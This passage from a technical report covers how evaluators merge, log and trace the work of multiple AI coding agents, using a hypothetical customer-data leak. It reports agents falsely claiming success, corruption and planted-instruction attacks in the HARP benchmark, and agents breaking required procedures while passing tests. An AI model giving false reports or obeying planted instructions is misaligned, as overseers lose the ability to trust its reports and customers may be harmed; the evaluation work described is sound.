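Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages still did much worse than a single agent, as pairs of GPT-5 agents had. The improvement came mainly from letting the agents see each other's code. On the full benchmark, pairs with a shared repository still did slightly worse than a single agent, and only pairs with a lead agent did better.

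Du and colleagues report Relic's best-known result, a 79.1% success rate (371 of 469 tasks), after excluding 183 tasks that they consider broken. This rate isn't comparable to rates for the whole benchmark. If Relic had failed all of the excluded tasks, its rate on the full 652 would be 57%.

The evaluator's merge procedure also changed between the original experiments and the GPT-5.5 runs. As ProKil describes it, the newer evaluator first checks whether the two patches are identical, then tries a standard merge, and finally uses the lead agent's patch alone. The first check fixed a fault found in a run where both agents had merged each other's work so thoroughly that they submitted the same 243-line patch. The evaluator tried to apply it twice, got an empty result and failed both features. After the fix, the same two patches passed both. Another attempted fix made the evaluator accept a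 malformed patch that it had previously rejected, and a union merge then produced a program with duplicate functions that wouldn't run. In both cases the score depended on the evaluator's code while the agents' work stayed the same.

### A small model that settles trivial conflicts

Two patches can conflict because the agents indent code differently. Khatua and colleagues didn't want to fail a pair for that, so they trained a small language model to resolve such conflicts. They collected passages where real patches had conflicted, used GPT-4o to write variations on them, and used GPT-5 to write a reference solution for each. The trained model receives only the conflicting passage and five lines on either side. The researchers kept it small and local so that it would resolve only trivial conflicts.

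The evaluator starts with a standard merge. If the result doesn't pass the tests, it tries a union merge, and if that fails too, it calls the trained model. The success rates after each step show how much each repair contributes:

| Agents | Standard merge | After union merge | After trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no messages | 13.9% | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5, with messages | 20.4% | 26.6% | 27.9% |
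| Average of five models, no messages | 8.6% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Average of five models, with messages | 10.7% | 16.0% | 17.1% |

Khatua and colleagues conclude that the trained model has little effect on the scores, and the figures support this, with an average gain of about one percentage point. But the union merge is also a repair, and it adds five to eight percentage points, nearly doubling the average success rate when the agents exchange no messages.

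The union merge also affects one of the benchmark's main findings. After a standard merge, GPT-5 pairs that could send messages scored 6.5 points higher than pairs that couldn't, but after the union merge the difference disappeared. Whether messages help GPT-5 agents work together therefore depends on how their code is merged.

In a hazard check, using tests to select the merge can change the verdict. In the nightly report, a union merge with A's lines first uploads only sales totals and leaks nothing. It also breaks A's feature, so A's test fails and the evaluator tries the next repair. A repair that passes every test has to include both the full records and the upload, so it is harmful. An evaluator who stopped at the first merge that ran would have judged the program harmless. Repairing the merge until every test passes is a reasonable way to build the artifact if the company would also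 keep trying until everything worked.

### When the evaluator repairs the merge

An evaluator who repairs a merge writes part of the artifact, but one who refuses to repair it may count a trivial conflict as a safe result. The conflict over the file name shows both problems. B's upload line is outside the conflicting block, so every merged version contains it. The example assumes that agent C has already made the storage public.

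| What the evaluator does with the conflict | What the program uploads | Are customer records public? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to merge | Nothing, because there is no program | Unknown |
| Keeps A's version of the block | Full records | Yes |
| Keeps B's version of the block | Sales totals | No |
| Keeps both, with A's lines first | Sales totals | No |
| Keeps both, with B's lines first | Full records | Yes |
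| Edits by hand: A's records, either file name | Full records | Yes |

A programmer at the company could settle this conflict in a minute, most likely by keeping A's records and picking a file name, and the merged program would then leak. If the evaluator refuses to merge and records the run as harmless, the run counts as evidence that the agents are safe only because they disagreed about a file name. Refusals would be frequent where agents work on the same code. On CooperBench, rejecting every textual conflict would mean rejecting even the separate reference solutions in 77.3% of the tasks.

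A repair that keeps B's version of the block discards A's feature, so the harmless result is not evidence of how the two changes behave together. A more capable resolver would make better repairs, but it could also change what the evaluator is measuring. A strong model that reads the whole program might notice the leak and remove it. It might also connect two parts that neither agent had connected.

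Simple rules, such as always keeping the later version, don't reliably reproduce what developers do either. Subramanian and colleagues took 162 conflicts between accepted pull requests and searched for the conflicting passages in the project's code after both had been merged. Among the 1,469 passages they could locate, the later pull request's version matched the final code 49.6% of the time, the earlier one's 28.4%, and both together 12.8%. In 23.8% of the passages, none of the three matched. These shares add up to more than 100% because some passages matched more than one rule.

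It is usually best to let the team under test merge its own code. When GPT-5.5 agents worked with a lead, 79% of their final patches conflicted, yet 61% of the pairs succeeded. The lead had already added the other agent's work to its own patch, so the evaluator could use that patch alone and get both features. Using only one patch is a poor rule for a pair without a lead, because it drops one agent's feature.

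If the team has no assembler, the evaluator can apply several simple resolutions and run the hazard check on each. Merging takes very little time; the replays by Subramanian and colleagues took a median of 0.02 seconds. If the versions that pass the function check get different verdicts, the evaluator should report which resolution produced each verdict. The evaluator should also put any lines they wrote by hand in a separate patch, so that readers can see how much of the harm depends on them.

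### Avoiding conflicts while the agents work

Some systems avoid the merge by having agents take turns. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) compares several arrangements on 14 tasks with closely connected features. When one agent finished its part and handed it to the next with an agreed interface, the agents passed 8 tasks. A single agent passed 5, and agents that just worked in parallel passed 2.

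Nikolaev's Claim Plane has each agent declare what it will change before it starts. A fixed program then lets compatible work run in parallel and makes the rest wait. On six CooperBench tasks, ordinary parallel work passed two. Claim Plane in its strictest setting passed all six, but only by making every pair of agents take turns. A simple setup where agents always took turns passed four, which suggests how much results can vary on six tasks. Nikolaev presents the results only as a check that the mechanism works.

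When agents take turns, the second can read the first one's code and might notice that full customer records are about to go to shared storage. An evaluator who tests agents in sequence to avoid merge conflicts may therefore get a different artifact than the same agents would have produced in parallel.

Agents can also edit one shared text at the same time, as people do in an online document. This usually relies on a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT). Each agent has a copy of the text, and the software sends every edit, with a unique identifier, to every copy. If two agents insert text at the same spot, the software keeps both insertions and uses their identifiers to put them in the same order in every copy. Copies that have received the same edits are then identical, even if the edits arrived in a different order.

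Suppose agents A and B replace the word `nightly` in the file name at the same time, A with `customers` and B with `office2`. The CRDT keeps both insertions, so every copy may end up with `/reports/customersoffice2.csv`. Nobody sees a conflict, even though neither agent chose that name.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this approach with up to five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent writes an outline of the program with a marker for each missing part. Another agent claims a part by writing its identifier next to the marker. It then waits 50 milliseconds, rereads the entry, and starts work only if its identifier is still there. This prevents two agents from writing the same part, and each agent can see the others' code as it appears.

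Pugachev ran each of six small web-programming tasks 50 times with agents in parallel and 50 times in sequence. The text converged in all 600 runs and no merge failed, but an inspection of 60 runs found semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched data types, at a rate of roughly 5% to 10%. That estimate is uncertain because Pugachev also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These can't be conflict rates if the overall rate is 10% or less, though they might be shares of all the conflicts found. Several of the semantic conflicts would also stop a program from compiling, so they would count as build conflicts under the layers described earlier.

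Agents working in parallel were up to 21% faster on one task and up to 39% slower on another. On the complex tasks, they wrote 82% to 189% more code, which explains part of the slowdown.

With shared editing, the evaluator has no repairs to deal with, because the final text exists as soon as the agents stop. But shared editing also removes textual conflicts, which are a useful warning that two agents had different plans for the same lines.

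### Integrating the work of subagents

Codex's subagents edit the same files as the main agent, so their work needs no merge either, but it still needs integration. Lyu and colleagues found that subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly chosen tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

The benefit of subagents shows earlier when tests check modules separately than when they run the whole program. On a benchmark that tests each module separately, GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for a single agent. On another benchmark, whose tests run the complete program, both setups scored zero after five minutes because no test can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules.

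Connected code also breaks easily. In long runs, the agents often edited code that every input passes through and made it reject valid inputs that other parts relied on. In one case, the main agent was building a compiler and added a check that rejected a line break after a quoted string, although every import line has such a break. It then ran 27 tests, all on programs one line long, and missed the fault. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 such faults in runs with subagents. In 14 of them, the agent had tested its edit without trying any input that the edit now rejected. Single agents made the same kind of mistake, but none of their 38 runs ended with a program that didn't build, while 2 of the 30 runs with subagents did.

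Sometimes the merged code lacks a piece that no agent was assigned to write. In an extra test, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide that access, so 69 tests failed. A harmful function in one of those libraries could have been dead code for the same reason.

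## Recording which agent produced what

After a merge, the evaluator has one program but may not know whose work is in it. Suppose agent A wrote a version of the nightly report that included full customer records, and later wrote one that included only order numbers. The evaluator needs to know which version was in the program on the night of the leak, but can't tell from the merged code alone.

### Provenance, traces and version histories

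Provenance is the record of which agent produced each part of an artifact, and from which inputs. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines it more broadly as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that produced, influenced or delivered a piece of data.

A trace lists events in order but doesn't record which ones influenced others. For example, it may show that agent A read the support team's request, the old program and a style guide, and then wrote a new version, but not which of the three affected what A wrote.

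A version history, such as Git's, lists the saved states of the files and the account that saved each one. Git can also show which change last altered each line. But if agent B re-indents the whole file, Git by default lists B as the last author of every line B touched, including the one where A added the customer records. If all the agents save their work under one account, the history doesn't show which agent made which change. The history also omits agent C's storage command.

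### The W3C PROV model

PROV, the W3C's model for provenance records, has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity, such as an edit, a merge or a program run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People, organisations and ordinary software can all be agents in PROV, so the company and its merge tool would count as agents alongside A, B and C.

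Seven relations connect these types:

| Relation | What it connects | Example from the nightly report |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity to an entity it used | A's edit → the original program |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An entity to the activity that produced it | A's version → A's edit |
| `wasInformedBy` | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | The merge → A's edit |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | An entity to an earlier one that shaped it | The merged program → A's version |
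| `wasAssociatedWith` | An activity to a responsible agent | A's edit → agent A |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An entity to a responsible agent | A's version → agent A |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | An agent to the one that gave it authority | Agent A → the company |

Most of the relations point from later to earlier, so an evaluator can work backwards from the final artifact. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The blogger can trace the chart to the step that drew it, then to the step that grouped the figures by region, and finally to a government dataset and a list of regions. The record lists the same chart company employee for both steps, so the blogger knows whom to ask.

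PROV treats every revision as a new entity, so A's two versions have separate entries and the record can show which one a merge used. The file's name alone would not distinguish between them.

PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. In Moreau and Missier's example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. A chain of use and generation is therefore necessary for a derivation but not sufficient, and whoever writes the record decides whether there was any influence. That is hard to judge when the agent is a language model, because it may read forty files and rely on one.

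### Prompts, responses and tool calls in PROV-AGENT

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, a language-model agent is a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool run is an activity linked to the agent, the inputs and the outputs. Each model call is also an activity, which uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings and generates a response. If a tool run depended on a model's response, a `wasInformedBy` link connects the run to the model call. Ordinary computing tasks belong to the same graph, so an evaluator can trace a model's response to a file that a conventional program later made from it.

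To capture these records, a programmer adds a short marker, called a decorator, above the function that implements a tool. The recording software, Flowcept, then saves the function's inputs and outputs whenever the function runs. It doesn't save them for tools without a decorator. A wrapper around the model saves prompts, responses and model settings in the same way.

Souza and colleagues evaluated their approach by demonstrating it on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings and a program scores them. One agent, based on GPT-4o, then chooses a setting. Its choice is an input to the decision about the next layer, so a mistake can spread through the whole print.

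The researchers ran five kinds of query on the records. They traced a decision back to the first sensor data, looked up the options and reasoning behind the decision for layer 2, and retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising choice. They also traced a decision forward to later layers, and searched both backward and forward from a faulty decision. They give no figures for how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the workflow. Because the workflow has only one analysis agent, the demonstration doesn't show whether the method can tell apart several agents' edits to one artifact.

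The software also stores only an agent's identifier and name, although the model allows for the versions of the agent and its tools. If a developer changed an agent's tools between two nights, the agent's entry would be the same for both nights.

### A log that supports reassembly

To rebuild an artifact, an evaluator needs six things in each log entry:

| Field | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
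|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A unique identifier, with the versions of the model and instructions | Two agents that share an account look like one |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the exact contents | Nobody can tell whether a file is the version in the log |
| Parent versions | The hashes of the versions a change started from | A merge can't be traced to particular edits |
| Reads and writes | Everything the agent opened, received, changed or created | Possible sources and side effects are missing |
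| Time | When the action began and ended | Nobody can match a run to the settings in force at that moment |
| Destination | The branch, folder, service or recipient | A finished version on a branch looks like one in use |

A content hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even one character in practice gives a different one. A hash therefore identifies a version even if somebody renames or moves the file. The evaluator must store the contents as well, because nobody can recover a file from its hash.

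Suppose the nightly program runs at 2:00 on Tuesday morning, and that afternoon a customer finds the records online. The company has this log, with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Time | Who | Action | Parent versions | Also read | Wrote | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:40 | Agent A | Put full records in the report | `3f1a` | Support team's request | `8c02` | A's branch |
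| 2 | Mon 10:15 | Agent B | Added the upload | `3f1a` | Second office's request | `d47e` | B's branch |
| 3 | Mon 11:05 | Agent C | Made the storage public | `e019` | Website team's request | `5b6d` | Storage settings |
| 4 | Mon 14:30 | Merge tool | Merged A's and B's work | `8c02`, `d47e` | Nothing | `71f9` | Main program |
| 5 | Mon 17:20 | Agent A | Cut the report to order numbers | `8c02` | Privacy guideline | `2e90` | A's branch |
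| 6 | Tue 02:00 | Scheduler | Ran the nightly program | None | `71f9`, `5b6d`, customer database | `c3a8` | Public storage |
| 7 | Tue 09:10 | Merge tool | Merged A's new version | `71f9`, `2e90` | Nothing | `a66b` | Main program |

The storage settings are not a file, so the logging software exports them as text before and after C's command and hashes both texts.

The evaluator starts at entry 6, the run that produced the public report. That run read program `71f9` and settings `5b6d`. Entry 4 is the merge that produced `71f9` from `8c02`, which came from A in entry 1, and `d47e`, which came from B in entry 2. Entry 3 shows that C wrote `5b6d`. The program that ran on Tuesday morning therefore combined A's first version with B's upload and used C's public setting.

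Two shortcuts would have led an evaluator to rebuild the wrong program, one that does not leak the records. An evaluator who downloaded the main program on Tuesday afternoon would get `a66b`, which exports only order numbers. One who took each agent's latest work from before 2:00 would pick A's `2e90`, because A had finished it by Monday evening, although nobody merged it until after the run.

The evaluator can check the answer by merging `8c02` and `d47e` again. If the result has the hash `71f9`, the rebuilt program matches the one that ran, character for character.

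### Logging paired runs in HARP

Evaluators who build their own test can log things a company would not know, such as exactly where a fault began. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated finance system. A router sends each request to some of seven specialist agents, which handle jobs such as fraud detection and risk assessment, and a decision component approves or rejects requests for action. All of them use GPT-4o-mini. The researchers corrupted part of the system, for instance by lowering a risk rating, and measured how far the effects spread. In each of 12 scenarios, they ran 100 requests, half of which triggered the attack.

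HARP runs every request twice, first without interference and then with the corruption switched on. The evaluator resets the customer database before each run. Without the second reset, a money transfer in the clean run would change the balances that the corrupted run starts from.

The evaluator stores both traces before computing any score, so that others can rescore the runs later. A trace contains the router's choices, each agent's output, the tool calls and their results, any action by a defence, the final decision and snapshots of the database. A separate "oracle log", which the agents can't see, lists each corruption and the agent, tool and fields it affected, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer from the transcript where the corruption started.

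The pairs make it possible to measure spread. For each agent, HARP scores how much its behaviour differs between the clean and the corrupted run. It then computes

amplification = (sum of scores for all agents that took part) / (sum of scores for the corrupted agents).

With one corrupted specialist and no defence, the average ratio was 3.91, meaning that the other agents' outputs together changed nearly three times as much as the corrupted agent's own. The average was between 1.47 and 1.64 for colluding agents, corrupted shared information and delayed attacks. Those attacks target several agents from the start, which makes the denominator larger, so a lower ratio doesn't mean less damage. Delayed attacks had the highest impact score.

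The scores measure difference from a clean run, but a language model may answer differently in two clean runs. An evaluator who copies this design should also compare clean runs with each other to see how much of the difference is due to chance. For coding agents, the evaluator should also add content hashes and parent versions, which HARP's list of trace fields lacks. HARP doesn't need them because it compares decisions and has no files to merge.

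### Traceable handoffs between specialised agents

A record of every handoff can show where a wrong answer entered a chain of agents. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied chains of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of three models on 673 multiple-choice questions from AGIEval (general exam questions), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic).

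Each arrangement ran in two forms. In the simple form, each agent just passed its answer on. In the traceable form, the agents passed their answers on in a fixed format, and the system saved every stage's input and output. These are the shares of correct final answers for some of the arrangements, with the simple form first:

| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
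| GPT-4o in all roles | 57% → 77% | 73% → 89% | 71% → 71% |
| Claude in all roles | 89% → 90% | 61% → 98% | 80% → 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles | 92% → 94% | 99% → 99% | 81% → 85% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87% → 92% | 72% → 99% | 81% → 84% |
| Gemini alone, no chain | 92% | 99% | 84% |

Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 comparisons (eight arrangements on each of three collections), stayed the same in two and fell by at most 2.3 percentage points in the other five. The best traceable chains were only about one point better than Gemini alone. Barrak estimates that traceable chains cost two to three times as much as single models and were roughly eight to ten times slower.

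Barrak credits the structured handoff for the gains, but some of them may have another cause. In the study, Claude answered 46% of the PythonIO questions wrongly when it worked alone, but only 4% as planner. The planner goes first and receives nothing from another agent, so the handoff can't explain its improvement. Different instructions or a different answer format might, and they could also account for part of the rise from 61% to 98%. It isn't obvious how saving the records would make answers more accurate.

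The records are more clearly useful for finding the origin of an error. Barrak attributes an error to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. For example, the executor is at fault if it replaces the planner's correct answer with a wrong one and the critic leaves it unchanged. The same records show how often each model repaired or spoiled the previous stage's answer. As executor, Claude had a repair rate of 10% and a harm rate of 0.25%.

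If all three answers are wrong, the rule always attributes the failure to the planner, even if the other agents would have made the same mistake on their own. This may overstate how many failures start with the plan. The rule also requires a known correct answer to compare each stage with.

### Where the trail breaks

A hash identifies only exact copies, so it can't link a text to an agent's rewrite of it. Suppose agent A reads agent B's upload function and writes a shorter one that does the same thing. The new function has a different hash, and the only link between the two in the log is the record that A read B's function. An evaluator can count everything an agent read as a possible source, but the list may be very long. Comparing the texts will find close copies but miss the same idea in different code. To learn whether a source mattered, the evaluator has to run the agent again without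 it.

Asking the agents for their sources is easier, but their answers can be wrong. In the earlier DecompBench example, an agent reported success after a task that had changed nothing. HARP's tests include a defence called IntegrityGuard that checks for false reports. A model compares each agent's output with that agent's tool record. It blocks the output if the two conflict, or if the agent acted on the wrong customer or account or obeyed an instruction planted in its data.

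| Type of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, IntegrityGuard | Harmless requests handled normally, IntegrityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted specialist | 58% | 25% | 67% |
| Corrupted shared information | 71% | 5% | 67% |

IntegrityGuard stopped many attacks but also interfered with a third of the harmless requests. Rahman and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so these figures show that a tool record can expose a false account, but they don't measure how often agents give one by accident. Without a defence, the final answers hid the manipulation in 94% to 98% of cases by HARP's measure. An evaluator should therefore store an agent's list of sources as a claim, next to the tool record that might contradict it.

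Logs also omit whatever happens outside the logged tools. If agent C had opened the storage through the provider's website, entry 3 might not exist. The evaluator could still tell from the hashes that something outside the log had changed the settings, though not what. Entry 6 records that the run used settings `5b6d`, and no entry would record anyone writing them. If the scheduler had logged only the program it ran, the evaluator would have no sign that an entry was missing.

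Some gaps come from the cost of storage. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's guide *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) describes the records of coding agents as a "wall of text" that is expensive to keep and hard to understand. An operator who filters out file reads to save space also deletes the evidence of what each agent had seen.

### Open logging standards

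Agents from different companies may log the same action under different names, which makes their records hard to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing common names for generative AI records. Its basic record, the span, describes one operation, such as a model call, with its start and end times. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered.

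The conventions make recording message content optional, so a log can follow them and identify every agent while omitting everything the agents read and wrote. An evaluator should turn on content recording before the run starts, and add content hashes and parent versions as extra fields.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. The current text is in a separate repository, according to a notice on the project's web page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. Because field names may change, an evaluator should record which version of the conventions a log follows.

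Companies are adopting OpenTelemetry anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces from its Claude platform in OpenTelemetry's format.

Agents may improve coverage by adding recording code themselves. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does this for frameworks that developers use to build AI applications. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. A tool called Weaver then checks the records the code emits against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the result. A check like this could still miss an operation that emits no record.

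### Naming the responsible agent from a log

When a log doesn't record parent versions, someone has to work out from the text which agent caused a failure. Researchers call this failure attribution and often test it on the Who&When benchmark. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the benchmark as 184 failed runs of two multi-agent systems based on GPT-4o. A label on each run marks the decisive error, the earliest one that caused the failure.

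Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method finds the labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in one run and choosing any of its steps counts as correct.

The difference matters when rebuilding a program. In the log of the nightly report, a method that picks entry 5 instead of entry 1 names the right agent, A, but would lead the evaluator to the harmless version. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score, which accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the correct one. A near miss can help a person reading through a transcript, but in reassembly it may point to a different agent's work.

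Methods are clearly better at naming the agent responsible for a failure than at finding the step that caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several methods on Who&When, and all were markedly less accurate for steps than for agents. One reason may be that repetitive and irrelevant log entries distract language models from the step that matters, as Zhu (2026) argues in *StepFinder*. Zhu instead uses a small model that scores each step without generating text. It found the right step more often than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

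Test conditions can also make attribution easier than it is in practice. A method that is given the task's correct answer can search for the point where the agents departed from it, but an evaluator investigating a leak has no such answer. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answers from every method it compares and removes notes that would reveal where the researchers planted an error. Its tests cover three kinds of multi-agent system, including one in which agents debate and one in which they work in a fixed sequence.

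Who&When's labels are based on the assumption that each failure has one decisive error. *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. That suits a run in which two agents made separate mistakes, but three agents contributed to the nightly report and none of their steps was a mistake. A method trained to find errors might name agent C, because opening the storage looks most suspicious, and overlook A and B. If the log records parent versions, the evaluator can look up all three contributions without deciding who was at fault, then rebuild the program with each one removed in turn to see whether the leak still occurs.

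## Outputs that are revised, overwritten or deleted

With a good log, an evaluator can rebuild the program that ran on a particular night. But agents revise, overwrite and delete their work, so a program that leaks one day may be harmless the next. The evaluator therefore has to decide which points in time to assess.

### Three readings of a history

Call the environment states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, where s₀ is the state before the agents start and s_T is the last one. As before, h is the hazard check, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. An evaluator can ask whether the last state is harmful, whether any state was ever harmful, or whether everything the agents wrote contains the pieces of something harmful:

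last state = h(s_T)

any state = max(h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(s_T))

union = max of h(v₁, v₂, …, v_k) over every choice of one version vᵢ from each Vᵢ

In the formula for the union, the artifact has k parts, and Vᵢ holds every version of part i, including those that an agent later overwrote or deleted. A harmful last state counts as harm under all three readings, but harm under one of the readings doesn't require a harmful last state, as two timelines of the nightly report show.

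In the first timeline, the storage is public for one night:

| Time | Event | Can a stranger download customer records? |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 14:30 | A's full records and B's upload go live | No |
| Mon 17:00 | C makes the storage public | No, because it holds no report yet |
| Tue 02:00 | The nightly program uploads full records | Yes |
| Tue 09:00 | C makes the storage private again | No |

In the second, agent A changes its mind before agent C starts:

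| Time | Event | Can a stranger download customer records? |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00 | A's full records and B's upload go live | No |
| Mon 12:00 | A puts the report back to sales totals | No |
| Mon 15:00 | C makes the storage public | No |
| Tue 02:00 | The nightly program uploads sales totals | No |

An evaluator who arrives at noon on Tuesday gets these verdicts:

| Reading | First timeline | Second timeline | Question it answers |
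|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | No harm | No harm | Is it safe to leave the system as it is? |
| Any state | Harm | No harm | Were customer records ever public? |
| Union | Harm | Harm | Did the agents write everything a leak needs? |

The last state is the wrong reading for a company deciding whether to warn its customers, because it doesn't show that the records were public for seven hours. The union can suggest an exposure that never happened. In the second timeline, the full records, the upload and the public storage all existed on Monday, but never at the same time. The union is still useful if somebody might restore A's first version from the repository's history.

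Undoing a change to a program doesn't remove output the program has already produced, as with the old draft in the report folder. If A had waited until Tuesday to go back to sales totals, and C had opened the storage an hour later, Monday night's full report would still have been there. Under the any-state reading, that would count as a leak.

The union should include only writes that took effect. In one test run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent requested a change it had no permission to make. The environment rejected the request, and its state did not change. The trace contains the request, but counting it as a write would produce a state that never existed.

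Agents can also undo a repair, so the result depends on when it is checked. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored single agents to the moment just after a real mistake and checked whether they corrected it, both during the run and at its end. In one set of tasks, agents given repair guidance corrected the mistake in 57 runs, then undid the correction in 10 of them. Checking only at the moment of repair would have counted all 57 as fixed.

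A check of the final state can also miss harm if it only tests whether the task succeeded. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's tests left the original mistake in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which also studied single agents, found that 48 of 58 customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores had broken a required procedure, such as asking for confirmation.

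### Recovering past states

The any-state reading needs the past states, and an evaluator can get them from snapshots, version histories or a replay of logged writes.

A snapshot is a copy of the environment at one moment, so it misses whatever happens before the next one. For example, daily snapshots at noon would show private storage on both days of the first timeline. A harm rate based on snapshots is therefore a minimum.

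Combining snapshots from different times can also produce a false record. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves an agent's files and running programs together with the information needed to reverse its changes to remote services. They warn that separate copies of local and remote state could describe an environment that never existed. In the second timeline, a copy of the program from 11:00 and a copy of the storage settings from 16:00 would together show a leak that never happened.

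Copying only the files loses the in-memory state of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured a restore that copied an agent's files, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier actions. The restore took 14.2 seconds, of which copying the files took only 4%.

A version history takes little effort to use and is exact for the files it covers. It omits changes like C's storage command and any draft that an agent overwrote before saving it.

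To replay a log, the evaluator starts from s₀ and applies each logged write in order. If wᵢ is the i-th write, then

s_t = w_t( … w₂(w₁(s₀)) … ).

Replay can reproduce every state between two snapshots only if the log is complete and contains the values the agents wrote, and if each write runs exactly once. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents that work on live services, distinguishes writes that replace a value from writes that add to existing data. Setting storage to public twice has the same effect as doing it once, but adding an order to a database twice creates two orders.

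Some live systems are too large to copy and too complex to replay, so CoAgent uses two other methods to query their earlier states. For something like the list of running programs, it saves the query's result after every write and looks up the old result later. For a database, it can undo the later writes in reverse order, run the query, and then let the affected agents redo their work. The undo works only if the tool saved the necessary data before the write. For example, a deleted database can't be rebuilt unless the tool copied its contents first.

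### Lost updates

In a lost update, one agent silently overwrites another's work. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) defines this as a case where two agents read the same version of an item and both save a change based on it, and the second agent to save does not reread the item after the first save. An evaluator can check this definition from a log.

Suppose agents A and B edit the live program in a shared folder. Both open version 1. A saves version 2, which exports full records. B then saves version 3, which is version 1 plus the upload, so A's change is lost. If C makes the storage public, the program publishes only sales totals. There is no harm under the last-state and any-state readings, but there is under the union. The same agents would have caused a leak if B had opened the file a minute later, after A had saved version 2.

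Khan had four agents write to one shared item, with each save replacing the previous one. Work was lost without warning in all 20 trials. In a larger experiment, the same rule kept only 10 of 40 contributions per trial. Users of real systems have the same problem. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer whose parallel agents' updates were missing from the final state because the framework had combined them incorrectly.

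Keeping every contribution isn't always better. When Khan's agents wrote a single text together, a model judged the result contradictory in every run that preserved all contributions, compared with 85.6% of runs in which the last save overwrote earlier ones. An evaluator who restored lost updates would also be changing the artifact, because the team's final version lacks A's change. A version that includes it belongs to the union reading.

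Some systems prevent lost updates by numbering the versions of every file. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent save a file only if nobody has changed that file, or any other file the agent has read, since the agent last looked. Otherwise it rejects the save and shows the agent what changed. On one coding benchmark, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests with this system, compared with 63.8% when they worked in isolated copies and merged them at the end.

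Checking the other files matters because an agent can build on outdated information without overwriting anything. While developing CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues had two agents work on a system that runs many online services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. A repair agent had to find and fix them, and a release agent had to create a trial copy of one of them. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the release agent read the version number before the repair, so the new copy ran the bad version even though both agents reported success.

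Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If the repair came first, the copy would get the good version, and if the copy came first, the repair agent would find and fix it. An evaluator who reconstructs the outcome by rerunning the agents one at a time would therefore get a working system. Replaying the logged writes in their original order reproduces the faulty system, because the log contains the version number that the release agent used.

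Ordinary tests often miss deleted work. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested how single coding agents cope when something changes in the middle of a task. In one case, a collaborator added a function that other code could call. The agent used it at first but later removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed because none covered the new function, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work found the loss.

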